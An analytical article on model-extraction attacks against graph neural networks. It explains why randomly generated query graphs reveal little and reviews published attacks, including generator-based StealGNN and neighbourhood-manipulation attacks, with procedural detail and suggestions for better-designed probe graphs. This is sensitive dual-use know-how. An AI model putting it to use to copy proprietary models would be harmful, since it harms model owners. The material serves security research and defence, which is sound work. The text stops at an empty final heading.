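# Stealing graph neural networks: why random query data is weak, and what knowledge of features, structure or shadow data changes

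## Node classification, model stealing and three kinds of random query

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually a list of attributes for each node. Online shops use GNNs to recommend products, and chemists use them to predict the properties of molecules. Some owners sell access to a trained GNN through an online interface but keep the model itself secret. A customer can sometimes copy the model anyway by sending queries and training a second model on the answers. The quality of the copy depends on whether the customer's queries use real data from the owner's graph, similar data from elsewhere, or data the customer made up.

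### A graph and a model that classifies its nodes

The usual example is a citation network. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and a node's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. Take three papers and a three-word vocabulary of "neuron", "gene" and "proof". Paper 1 contains only "neuron", paper 2 contains "neuron" and "gene", and paper 3 contains "gene" and "proof". Their feature vectors, (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), are the rows of the feature matrix X. Paper 1 cites paper 2, and paper 2 cites paper 3. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. X and A together make an attributed graph. Node classification means predicting a class for every node, here the paper's research field, when only a few nodes are labelled.

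Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that many stealing experiments attack, the graph convolutional network (GCN). With two layers it computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. W₀ is a matrix of learned weights that turns each node's word vector into a shorter list of numbers (16 in Kipf and Welling's citation experiments). Â mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. W₁, a second matrix of learned weights, turns these numbers into one score per class. The outer Â mixes the scores among neighbours again, and softmax converts each node's scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability.

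The GCN uses the edges only through Â. To build Â, one adds an edge from every node to itself, so that its own features are included, and then divides the entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where d is the number of edges at a node, counting the one to itself. In the example, d is 2, 3 and 2. In the update for paper 1, its own features therefore have a weight of 1/2, those of paper 2 have a weight of 1/√6 (about 0.41), and those of paper 3 have a weight of zero. Leaving the learned weights aside, one multiplication by Â changes paper 1's features from (1, 0, 0) to (0.91, 0.41, 0). Paper 1 now has a nonzero value for "gene", although the word never occurs in its text. A second multiplication adds the features of paper 3, two citations away, with a weight of 1/6. A paper three citations away would have no influence on paper 1 in a two-layer GCN.

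### The standard datasets

Papers on stealing GNNs often use the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The node, edge, class and feature counts in the table come from Kipf and Welling. The last two columns come from *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of stealing attacks and defences.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Unique undirected edges | Edge homophily |
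|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 5,278 | 0.810 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 4,614 | 0.739 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 44,325 | 0.802 |

Edge homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. In Cora, about four in five citations link papers in the same field. If the seven fields were equally large and citations were random, the share would be about one in seven.

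The GCN's accuracy depends heavily on these edges. Kipf and Welling trained their GCN with 20 labelled papers per class, tested it on 1,000 others, and repeated the test with a network that uses only X. Accuracy fell from 81.5 to 55.1 percent on Cora and from 70.3 to 46.5 percent on CiteSeer. On PubMed the drop was smaller, from 79.0 to 71.4 percent, so word vectors alone give fairly good accuracy there. A copy of a GCN therefore has to reproduce its use of the neighbours too, at least on Cora and CiteSeer.

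All three citation networks are small, sparse and homophilic, with an average of 2.8 to 4.5 links per paper. A result that holds on them may well depend on neighbours being alike. Not every graph is homophilic, so Zhao and colleagues added RomanEmpire, which has an edge homophily of 0.291, to their benchmark.

### How an attacker steals a model

Model stealing, also called model extraction, needs only the access an ordinary customer has. The attacker sends the service (the victim model) a query about a node and records the answer. Some services return only the predicted class, called a hard label. Others return a probability for each class, or even the vector the model uses to represent the node internally. The attacker can obtain answers for a limited number of nodes, called the query budget, and keeps querying until the budget runs out.

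The attacker then builds a graph from the queried nodes and any available features and edges, and trains a surrogate model on it, using the victim model's outputs as labels. When the attacker knows the edges, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, add the neighbours of the queried nodes to this training graph. The victim's outputs depended on those neighbours, and a surrogate trained on isolated nodes cannot learn their influence.

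The surrogate's weights need not match the victim's. Researchers judge a copy by its behaviour, because in general an attacker could not recover the exact weights from answers alone. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that scaling up the weights going into a neuron and scaling down the weights coming out of it by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. In the GCN formula, for example, doubling one column of W₀ and halving the matching row of W₁ leaves Z unchanged.

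They do so with two measures, which can easily differ. Fidelity is the share of test nodes on which the surrogate and the victim predict the same class, and accuracy is the share on which a model predicts the true class. Suppose ten test papers belong to fields P, Q and R, and the victim classifies only four of them correctly.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
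| True class | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | R | R | R |
| Victim | P | P | Q | Q | Q | R | R | R | P | P |
| Faithful surrogate | P | P | Q | Q | Q | R | R | R | P | Q |
| Accurate surrogate | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | R | R | P |

The faithful surrogate repeats nine of the victim's ten answers, including mistakes, so its fidelity is 90 percent and its accuracy is 40 percent. The accurate surrogate classifies nine papers correctly but matches the victim on only five, so its accuracy is 90 percent and its fidelity is 50 percent.

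A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity cannot differ this much when the victim is accurate. On any node the victim classifies correctly, the surrogate is correct exactly when it agrees with the victim, so the two measures can differ by at most the victim's error rate. The victims that Wu and colleagues trained on the full graphs had accuracies of 81.6 percent on Cora, 71.3 percent on CiteSeer and 80.0 percent on PubMed, which limits the gap to roughly 18, 29 and 20 percentage points. One attack can therefore still have higher accuracy while another has higher fidelity.

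Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a working model without paying for one, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a stand-in for the victim on which to prepare further attacks, such as inputs that fool it. A thief needs only accuracy, and would prefer a surrogate that corrects the victim's mistakes. Reconnaissance requires fidelity, because the attacker needs the surrogate to reproduce those mistakes. Fidelity also measures more directly how much a set of queries has revealed about the victim, since a surrogate can reach high accuracy by learning the task from other data.

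Perfect fidelity is not a reasonable standard for either purpose. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which an attacker with the victim's complete training data and training settings reached at most 93.4 percent fidelity.

### What the service accepts as a query

Whether an attacker can submit made-up data depends on the kind of service. A transductive model works on the graph it was trained on. The customer names a node, for example by a paper's identifier, and the service looks up the node's features and edges in its own records, so the query cannot include invented ones. The attacker could at most try to get invented data into the owner's graph, for instance by opening accounts in a network that scores its own members, and would then have to wait for the owner to include it.

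An inductive model also accepts new nodes and new graphs that the client uploads. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a query to such a service as a node together with its surroundings, up to as many steps away as the model has layers. The attacker controls the model's entire input, and nothing in the interface prevents the upload of pure noise.

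Shen and colleagues seem to go too far when they call stealing in the transductive setting unrealistic because earlier attacks assumed that the attacker's query graph was also part of the victim's training data. The attacker can be a customer who is already in the data, as in Wu and colleagues' example of a credit network, where the attacker opens several accounts, knows their profiles and transactions, and asks for their scores. But uploaded query graphs matter more and more if Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, are right that inductive models are gaining importance in applications.

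The GCN can fall on either side of this line. Kipf and Welling used it transductively, on one fixed graph, but the sizes of W₀ and W₁ depend only on the number of features, hidden units and classes. For Cora that makes 1,433 × 16 plus 16 × 7, or 23,040 weights, and the same weights run on any graph whose nodes have 1,433 features. Whether the model can be queried with a different graph therefore depends more on the owner's interface than on the formula. Experiments that send generated graphs to a GCN rest on the unstated assumption that the interface accepts them.

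### Three things called "random"

A good deal of confusion about random queries comes from the word itself, because papers use it for practices that have little in common.

One kind of random query picks real nodes at random, as Wu and colleagues do. Only the choice of papers is random; their words and the citations around them are genuine. Such queries are not weak. With a quarter of the nodes and knowledge of the edges around them, Wu and colleagues' surrogates matched the victim on roughly 85 to 90 percent of test nodes.

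Another practice is to put random features or random edges on an otherwise real graph. For example, an attacker might download the public friendship links of a social network and fill in the private profiles at random. The attacker can send this random data to an inductive victim as part of a query, or use it only in the surrogate's training graph while the victim answers from its own real records. The second option also works against a transductive service. It gives the attacker sound answers, but the surrogate trains on them paired with partly random inputs.

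Finally, an attacker can generate the whole graph at random. Kipf and Welling generated such graphs to measure training time, distributing 2N edges uniformly at random among N nodes. To query a Cora model with one, an attacker would also have to draw 1,433 feature values for each node. *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called StealGNN that also uses no real graph data, but it trains a graph generator to produce its queries instead of drawing them at random.

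The claim that random data is weak applies to invented features or edges and to wholly generated graphs, not to real nodes picked at random. A general version of the claim predates the work on GNNs. Jagielski and colleagues wrote that extraction by training a surrogate is hard without natural data, but they did not test this. They assumed that the attacker could collect real unlabelled data, and added that progress in generative models would probably make this assumption unnecessary.

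### What an attacker may know

An attacker's query data can fall anywhere between pure noise and the owner's full graph, and Wu and colleagues sort the cases in between by whether the attacker knows node features, graph structure or shadow data. The known features are usually only those of the nodes the attacker controls, while the known structure may be the edges around those nodes or the entire network. Attackers often have one without the other. For example, a social network may show who is friends with whom but hide the profiles, and a leak from a bank may expose profiles without transactions.

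The third kind is a shadow graph, a different graph from the same domain as the victim's training graph, such as another community within the same large network. Shen and colleagues give their attacker similar data for queries. Their query nodes are drawn at random from the same dataset as the training graph and need not overlap with it.

Each kind of knowledge can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. Wu and colleagues built attacks for seven of them. They left the eighth, where the attacker has no features, no edges and no shadow graph, as an open problem. They argued that someone who sees only the returned labels would struggle to find any link between inputs and outputs.

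## Why randomly generated graphs tell an attacker little: the argument from how the model works

Wu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker without any graph data must fail. In a later survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) write that random data is less effective for graphs because graphs, as collections of nodes and edges, "generally contain more degrees of freedom". A degree of freedom here is a choice an attacker has to make when inventing a query, such as whether to join two nodes.

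The survey covers more than 100 papers but gives no citation or experiment to support this sentence. It is also unclear whether the sentence means that random graphs are less effective than real graphs, or less effective than random images are against an image model. Only the second comparison would show that graphs are a special case.

Zhuang and colleagues give more specific reasons why graphs are harder to synthesise than images. Real graphs differ widely in how their nodes connect and cluster, a node's features have to fit its place among its neighbours, and an edge either exists or does not, whereas a pixel can change gradually. The lack of gradual change in edges is a problem only for an attacker who trains a generator by small adjustments, because drawing edges at random involves no such training. The need for features to fit the edges also applies to random graphs, but it concerns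 which combinations are realistic and has little to do with how many combinations there are.

### Counting the choices

A query graph of n nodes, each with d yes-or-no features, involves nd choices about features and n(n−1)/2 choices about edges. For ten nodes with Cora's 1,433 features, there are 14,330 feature choices and 45 edge choices, so edges account for about 0.3 percent of the total.

The edges' share of the degrees of freedom grows with the graph, because the number of possible edges rises with the square of the number of nodes. At Cora's full size of 2,708 nodes, there are about 3.88 million feature bits and 3.67 million possible edges. Edges therefore add little to the total in a small query graph, but roughly double it in one as large as Cora.

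The size of the input space alone explains little about graphs in particular, because images have many degrees of freedom too. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with eight bits for each of three colours, takes 24,576 bits, more than the 14,375 of the ten-node graph. Nearly all combinations of the image's bits look like static. The attacker needs to imitate the effect of the victim's weights, and a two-layer GCN for Cora has the same 23,040 weights however large the query graph is.

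A better explanation may come from how a GNN processes a random graph. The numbers in the next three subsections are illustrations derived from simple assumptions, not measurements from an attack.

### Averaging makes random nodes look alike

A GNN mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, and a mixture of many random values comes out almost the same every time. If a feature has variance σ² across nodes, the average of m independent values has variance σ²/m.

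An attacker might generate a graph with 2,708 nodes, giving each node each word with probability 0.5 and joining each pair of nodes with probability 0.5. A node would then have about 1,353 neighbours on average, compared with 3.9 for a paper in Cora. All the nodes would have similar degrees, so multiplying by Â would be close to averaging each feature over a node and its neighbours. Each feature starts as 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.5/√1,354, or about 0.014, so nearly all values lie between 0.47 and 0.53. With Cora's average degree, the standard deviation would be about 0.23.

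The second layer averages these near-identical values again, so the victim model computes almost the same scores for every node and probably predicts the same class for nearly all of them. The attacker therefore learns little more from 2,708 queries than from one.

Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan (2023), in *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this for GCNs. They draw all node features independently from one distribution and join each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. At every layer, the probability that all node vectors lie within any given distance of one common vector tends to one as the graph grows. The proof needs only mild conditions on the features and the activation function, and it applies to both trained and untrained networks.

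The common vector is what the network would compute for a single node with average features. A very large, dense random graph therefore gives an attacker about as much information as one query, and a poor one, because it amounts to asking about a paper that contains half of every word. Adam-Day and colleagues also saw the effect in experiments on fairly small graphs and with a single layer, so it does not require many layers. They expect it to appear more slowly when the node vectors are long.

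A sensible attacker would not choose an edge probability of 0.5, which merely simplifies the arithmetic. Anyone who knows that citation networks are sparse can lower it to about 0.0014, which gives Cora's average of 3.9 neighbours. One round of averaging then removes only about half of the spread.

*Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) extends the convergence result to sparse random graphs and to networks that use means or attention. However, its main results concern a single output for the whole graph, computed by averaging over all nodes. In a sparse random graph, a node has only a few neighbours even when the graph is very large, so individual nodes can still differ. Averaging is therefore a fairly weak argument against sparse random graphs, though a strong one against dense ones.

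### Random edges break the link between neighbours

Sparse random graphs have a different problem, which is that most of their edges join nodes from different classes. In the Cora citation graph, 81% of edges join papers from the same field. If its seven fields were equally large, only about 14% of randomly drawn edges would.

Suppose a paper has four neighbours and the model gives all five papers equal weight. With Cora's homophily, papers from its own field make up on average (1 + 4 × 0.81)/5, or 85 percent, of the mixture. With random edges, they make up (1 + 4 × 0.14)/5, or 31 percent. The victim was trained mostly on mixtures dominated by one field's vocabulary, but the attacker queries it with mixtures of vocabulary from all seven fields.

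This calculation assumes real papers joined by random edges. If the features are random too, the nodes have no true field, and words such as "neuron" and "synapse" no longer tend to occur in the same paper. If each word appears with probability 0.5, a generated paper contains about 717 of the 1,433 words, far more than a real paper would.

Unrealistic queries are a problem because an attacker with a limited number of queries can only approximate the victim, and the surrogate is likely to match it best on inputs that resemble those queries. Researchers usually measure fidelity on real test nodes, which do not resemble random graphs. The problem would disappear if the surrogate matched the victim on every possible graph, since it would then match on real ones too.

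Indirect evidence suggests that similarity between neighbours matters. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) covers attacks on large models pretrained on many graphs. In one attack, the attacker could see only part of the node attributes and created synthetic queries by assuming homophily, meaning that neighbours are alike. The surrogates still reached reasonably strong fidelity. Because the attacker had some real data, the result does not show how well an entirely invented graph would work, but it suggests that invented data can be useful if it preserves homophily.

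The argument should be weaker for graphs in which neighbouring nodes are less alike. In RomanEmpire, most edges join nodes of different classes, so there is much less similarity between neighbours for random edges to destroy.

### Answers that nearly always name the same class

An answer is informative only to the extent that the attacker could not have predicted it. The standard measure of this unpredictability is entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers that name class k. If all seven classes are equally frequent, H is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits per answer.

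Now suppose that 95 percent of the answers name one class and that the other six classes share the remaining 5 percent equally. Then

H = 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(6/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.35 = 0.42 bits.

The attacker would need almost seven times as many answers to get the same number of bits. A more concrete problem is that, with 140 queries, each rare class has about a 31 percent chance of never appearing among the answers. On average, the surrogate would have no examples of nearly two of the seven classes, so it could not learn to predict them.

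Entropy is an upper limit on what a hard label can reveal about the victim. Labels spread evenly over seven classes could still be of little use to the attacker if the queried nodes were unlike any real node. A service that returns probabilities reveals more than this calculation suggests, because two nodes with the same predicted class can have different probabilities.

The victim model can give repetitive answers even when most of the graph is real. DeFazio and Ramesh (2020), in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who adds a few nodes to a social network, with features typical of another class. The new nodes' neighbours resemble one another and outnumber the new nodes, so the mixture of features may barely change. The model may then return the same labels as before, in which case the attacker learns nothing new.

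### Without edges, a GCN is an ordinary network

Averaging and random edges both reduce what an attacker learns through the influence of a node's neighbours. An attacker who can upload any graph can avoid this by leaving out the edges. DeFazio and Ramesh considered this option but rejected it as too conspicuous.

A node with no edge except the one to itself has d = 1, so its only nonzero entry in Â is 1/√(1 × 1) = 1. Multiplying by Â leaves such a node unchanged in both layers, so for a node with features x the GCN computes

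z = softmax( ReLU( x · W₀ ) · W₁ )

This is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, and it has the same weights as the GCN because edges add none. An attacker who knew the victim was a GCN and recovered W₀ and W₁ from edgeless nodes, up to the rescaling that leaves every output unchanged, could calculate the victim's output for any node in any graph.

This is a serious objection to the degrees-of-freedom argument. Without edges, the attacker only has to copy a network with 1,433 inputs, 16 hidden units and seven outputs. According to figures collected by Oliynyk and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues have already copied networks of this kind, with 12,500 to 100,000 weights, at a fidelity of at least 99.98 percent. This took roughly 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. Their queries are artificial but carefully chosen to find inputs at which a hidden unit switches between zero and a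 positive value. The method also needs precise numerical outputs, which a hard-label service does not provide.

The trick works less well against other GNNs, because some of them have weights that come into play only when a node has neighbours. GraphSAGE, a model designed for new nodes and graphs, often has one weight matrix for the node itself and another for its neighbours. Before the activation function, a layer of this kind computes

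W_s · x + W_n · (mean of the neighbours' features)

For a node without neighbours, the neighbour mean is zero under the convention in Adam-Day and colleagues' 2024 paper. The layer then outputs W_s · x, whatever W_n contains. An attacker using edgeless queries therefore could not distinguish a victim that ignores neighbours from one that depends on them heavily. This argument does not apply to the simpler GraphSAGE formula in Shen and colleagues' paper, which averages a node with its neighbours and has no separate neighbour weights.

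A graph attention network (GAT) computes a learned score s for each neighbour and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Many graph attention models count each node among its own neighbours. A node with no edges then has only one score, s, and its attention weight is exp(s)/exp(s) = 1 whatever s is, so the attacker learns nothing from the answer about how the model computes its scores. If the attacker adds one neighbour and the scores are 2 for the node and 0 for the neighbour, the attention weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the answer now depends on the scoring rule.

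The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Shen and colleagues also attack, multiplies a node's own features by 1 + ε, where ε is a learned number, and then adds the neighbours' features. An attacker who queries only nodes without edges can learn the combined effect of 1 + ε and the weights that follow it, but cannot separate the two.

| Model | First-layer result for an edgeless node, before later weights | What edgeless queries cannot reveal |
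|---|---|---|
| GCN | x · W₀ | Nothing about the weights |
| GraphSAGE with separate neighbour weights | W_s · x | The neighbour weights W_n |
| GAT that includes the node itself | W · x, with an attention weight of 1 | How the model scores neighbours |
| GIN | (1 + ε) · x | ε as distinct from later weights |

The attacker needs edges to learn the hidden parts, but the edges can be artificial. A single edge between two nodes is enough for the neighbour weights or attention scores to affect the output, and with only one neighbour, little averaging occurs to obscure that effect. Many tiny, deliberately designed graphs could therefore be much more useful than one large random graph with the same total number of nodes.

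### Random queries against linear, text and image models

If a GCN run on a graph without edges is just an ordinary network, evidence about random queries against ordinary networks is relevant to it. Past attacks on those networks do not support a general rule that random queries fail.

For linear models they can work perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) attacked, among other models, logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of one of two classes. Its inputs and outputs satisfy

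log( p / (1 − p) ) = w · x + b

Each query gives the attacker one linear equation for the unknown weights w and b. If a model with two features is queried at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and w·x + b equals 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, then b is 0.5 and w is (2, −1). A model with 1,433 features needs 1,434 independent equations, and random queries will almost certainly provide them. Oliynyk and colleagues report 100 percent fidelity for this attack at one query per weight, and note that the queries need not be real or meaningful. The number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

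Krishna and colleagues (2020) used random sequences of words, alongside real text, to steal models built on BERT, a pretrained language model, even though random words rarely make sense. Oliynyk and colleagues list fidelities between 72.5 and 92.8 percent for these experiments as a whole, including those with real text. The surrogates were also pretrained language models, so they already encoded much of the victims' information about language before the first query. A surrogate GCN usually starts from random weights, so the success of random text may not carry over to it.

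For images, pure noise can give an excellent copy of the victim or an almost useless one, depending on the experiment. Roberts and colleagues (2019) queried image classifiers with only noise, drawn from five distributions. With 600,000 queries, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 10.47 to 95.93 percent, against 88.62 to 99.03 percent for the victims.

Later image attacks mostly stopped relying on chance. Truong and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to produce images on which the surrogate and the victim disagreed as much as possible. After 20 million queries, their surrogate was 88.1 percent accurate, compared with 95.5 percent for the victim. Sanyal and colleagues (2022) reached 93.96 percent with 8 million queries against a victim that was also 95.5 percent accurate, although it returned only hard labels. They rewarded their generator for spreading its images almost evenly over the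 classes, which addresses the problem of a victim that keeps returning the same class. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts generative models among the techniques behind the rapid development of extraction attacks.

These attacks still needed far more queries than attacks with real images. Orekondy and colleagues (2019) sent 60,000 real images from outside the victim's domain and obtained a surrogate with 76.2 percent accuracy, compared with the victim's 78.8 percent. Truong and colleagues used more than 300 times as many queries. The victims and tasks were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that attacks on image models also need fewer queries when they use real data.

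I know of no reason in this history to think that graphs are uniquely resistant to made-up queries.

 Nobody in it compared random graphs with random images under equal conditions.

### The version of the claim that survives

The claim that random graphs waste queries is easier to defend when limited to an attacker who has a small query budget, receives only hard labels, and draws features and edges without regard to how real ones fit together or which classes the victim will predict. How much is wasted depends on the density of the graph and the type of GNN. The number of possible graphs does not explain why random ones are weak queries.

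The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues fits this narrower claim. Strong attacks designed for real data lost almost nothing when they lacked either the features or the edges, but they collapsed when they lacked both. Attacks designed to work without real data could match these strong attacks on graphs where the synthetic queries covered the classes well. If the number of possible graphs were the obstacle, an attacker with a trained generator, such as Zhuang and colleagues', should fail just as one who draws graphs at random does, because both face the same number.

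The mechanisms also lead to two predictions that experiments can test. Against a GCN, generated nodes with no edges should make better queries than the same nodes in a dense random graph. Among graphs with random edges, sparse ones should do better than dense ones, at least until the lack of homophily becomes the main problem.

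## Experiments with artificial query graphs

Experiments with artificial query graphs differ widely in how much real knowledge the attacker has. The attacker with the most knowledge controls part of the victim's graph and knows which words are typical of each class, while the one with the least has only random numbers and the victim's answers.

### Typical words in a real neighbourhood

DeFazio and Ramesh let their attacker control one node of the victim's graph and every node within two links of it. In a citation network, that means a paper, the papers linked to it, and the papers linked to those. The attacker can change these papers' words and links, query the victim model for new labels, and repeat. The attacker also knows, for each class, how often each word occurs and how many words a paper contains.

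Each repetition produces one artificial version of the neighbourhood, which DeFazio and Ramesh call a sample. To make a sample for genetics, the attacker decides how many words each paper gets and draws them according to their frequency in genetics papers. The attacker then links all the papers in the neighbourhood to one another and records the victim's answers. After making the same number of samples for every class, the attacker combines them as separate pieces of one large graph and trains a two-layer GCN on it.

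The extra links reduce the influence of papers the attacker cannot reach. A paper at the border of the neighbourhood has neighbours outside it, which also affect the victim's answer. Suppose a border paper has two neighbours inside and two outside, and the victim weights it and its four neighbours equally. The two outside papers then have 40 percent of the weight. If the neighbourhood has 23 papers and the attacker links them all to each other, the border paper has 22 neighbours inside, and the outside papers' share falls to 2/25, or 8 percent.

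The attacker estimates the remaining influence by comparing border papers with the central one, for which the two-layer victim's prediction depends only on papers the attacker controls. If the victim gives a border paper a higher probability for some class than it gives the central paper, the attacker attributes the excess to hidden neighbours of that class and invents some. The number invented is twice the excess times the border paper's number of links, so an excess of 0.1 at a paper with ten links leads to two invented neighbours. The attacker adds them only to the surrogate's training graph, so they require no queries.

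With ten samples per class, the surrogates matched the victim on an average of 77 percent of Cora's nodes across ten randomly chosen starting papers. The lowest fidelity was 64 percent, for a neighbourhood of only 11 papers, and the highest was 80 percent. DeFazio and Ramesh also varied the number of samples for four other starting papers.

| Dataset and starting node | Nodes in the neighbourhood | Fidelity, one sample per class | Fidelity, about 70 samples in total | Fidelity, about 700 samples in total |
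|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 675 | 48 | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Cora, 1956 | 13 | 36% | 81% | 82% |
| PubMed, 3028 | 16 | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| PubMed, 12759 | 75 | 72% | 81% | 82% |

The average neighbourhood in the ten-paper test had 46 papers, or 1.7 percent of Cora. This percentage understates how many labels the attack needs, because the attacker asks about the same papers repeatedly. Seventy samples of 46 papers require about 3,200 labels, more than the 2,708 papers in the whole dataset.

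Averaging makes large random graphs nearly useless, but it probably helps this attacker. Every paper in a fully linked neighbourhood gets almost the same mixture of words, and because those words all come from one class, the mixture resembles a typical paper in that class. The attacker also makes a separate graph for each class, so the surrogate's training data is likely to include examples of all of them.

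DeFazio and Ramesh also tried adding random features. Each time the attacker drew a word, they replaced it with a different random word with probability ε. Fidelity was highest at ε = 0, so random words did not help. This evidence is weak because DeFazio and Ramesh call the result preliminary and give no fidelity figures for other values of ε. They also suspect that some noise could help capture information missing from the attacker's word frequencies.

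The paper calls full access to a two-step neighbourhood "unrealistic in practice", because in a social network where people have hundreds of friends, it would take roughly 10,000 cooperating users. Good word frequencies for a network with 1,000 classes might also be unrealistic or too expensive to obtain. The attacker must know that the victim is a two-layer GCN, and the owner must not notice that a small neighbourhood has become fully linked and that its contents keep changing. Much of the information in the artificial queries comes from real papers.

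### Real feature vectors on random edges

An attacker might instead have realistic features but not know how the nodes connect. *Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) uses such an attacker as a baseline for a new attack designed to work with few queries. The baseline copies feature vectors at random from the real dataset and adds a little noise. It then divides the nodes into as many equal groups as there are classes, and joins two nodes with a probability of 0.3 if they share a group and 0.05 otherwise. The groups don't depend on the features, so linked nodes are no more alike than any other two nodes.

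With 135 such nodes as queries, the surrogate matched a GCN trained on Cora on only 27.3 percent of test nodes. Its accuracy was 26.57 percent and its macro F1 score was 6.0 percent, which suggests that it predicted the same class for every node. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of a class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the model finds. A model that always predicted one class with this accuracy would have an F1 score of 2 × 0.2657 / (1 + 0.2657), or 0.42, for that class and zero for the other six. The average is 0.06, which matches the reported score.

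The same calculation reproduces the macro F1 scores in 11 of the 16 combinations of dataset and victim that Song and colleagues tested, including all four with a GCN victim. A victim that gave nearly every query the same label would produce this result. Song and colleagues do not report how often the victim returned each label, so the surrogate's training could also have contributed.

The random graphs were denser than the real ones. The probabilities imply about 11 neighbours per node for Cora, compared with 3.9 in the real graph, and about 131 for PubMed, compared with 4.5. The experiment therefore combines random edges with heavy averaging, and sparser random graphs might do better. The best result, 71.0 percent fidelity, came from the Physics co-authorship network with an APPNP victim model. APPNP first classifies each node from its own features and keeps part of that result each time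 it mixes in the neighbours, which may protect it from unsuitable neighbours.

On Cora, random edges cannot be the only problem, because another attack in the same study used 135 real nodes with the real edges among them and reached only 29.6 percent fidelity against the GCN. The difference between the two attacks is much clearer on Physics, where the attack with real edges reached 93.9 percent with 1,724 real nodes and the random graph reached 50.6 percent with the same number of nodes.

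### A generator trained on the victim's answers

In StealGNN, an attack by Zhuang and colleagues, the attacker has no real nodes, edges or word frequencies. The attacker needs to know how many features the victim expects, which the service has to tell its customers anyway. A neural network called the feature generator turns random numbers into feature vectors for a whole graph, usually with 250 nodes. The generated values lie between −1 and 1, whereas real word vectors in Cora contain only zeros and ones, so a service that checked its inputs could reject the generated vectors.

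Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the edges:

- No edges at all, except from each node to itself.
- An edge between any two nodes whose features are similar enough. The measure is cosine similarity, fᵢ·fⱼ / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖fⱼ‖), which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The usual threshold is 0.1.
- A table with one adjustable number for every pair of nodes. To train it, the attacker blanks out some of the generated features and adjusts the table so that another GNN can restore them from the neighbours.

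Joining similar nodes gives a generated graph something like homophily, although the attacker has never seen a real edge.

Training alternates between the surrogate and the generator. The attacker sends a generated graph to the victim, receives a hard label for each node, and adjusts the surrogate to predict these labels. The attacker then adjusts the generator to produce graphs on which the surrogate predicts the victim's labels badly. As the surrogate improves on one kind of graph, the generator has to produce other kinds that the surrogate still gets wrong.

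This feedback makes the queries non-random, because each adjustment to the generator depends on the victim's earlier outputs, either directly or through the surrogate. The random numbers only make the graphs differ from one another.

The standard way to adjust the generator is to calculate a gradient, which shows how the mismatch would change if each generated value changed slightly. Calculating it through the victim would require the victim's weights, which the attacker doesn't have. Zhuang and colleagues get around this in three ways, which they call Types I, II and III.

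In Type I, the attacker estimates the gradient with extra queries. The attacker nudges the generated graph G by a small amount ε in a random direction u and compares the loss L, a measure of the mismatch, before and after:

estimated gradient = d · (L(G + εu) − L(G)) / ε · u

Here d is the number of values being nudged, and the attacker averages the estimate over two random directions. Hard labels are a problem for this method because a small nudge usually leaves the label unchanged. Zhuang and colleagues soften the labels first, for example from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), but a nudge that doesn't change the label doesn't change the softened version either. The estimate may therefore contain little information about the victim beyond the label itself.

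Type II avoids the estimate by treating the victim's labels as fixed and calculating the gradient through the surrogate alone. This works better as the surrogate becomes more like the victim.

Type III uses two surrogates and trains the generator to make them disagree. When they predict different classes for a node, at least one prediction must differ from the victim's, so the victim's label will correct at least one surrogate. At the end, the attacker averages the two surrogates' predictions. The three types performed similarly. Against a GCN trained on Cora, with adjustable edges, their fidelities were 94.0, 93.7 and 93.8 percent.

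### Trained and untrained graphs compared

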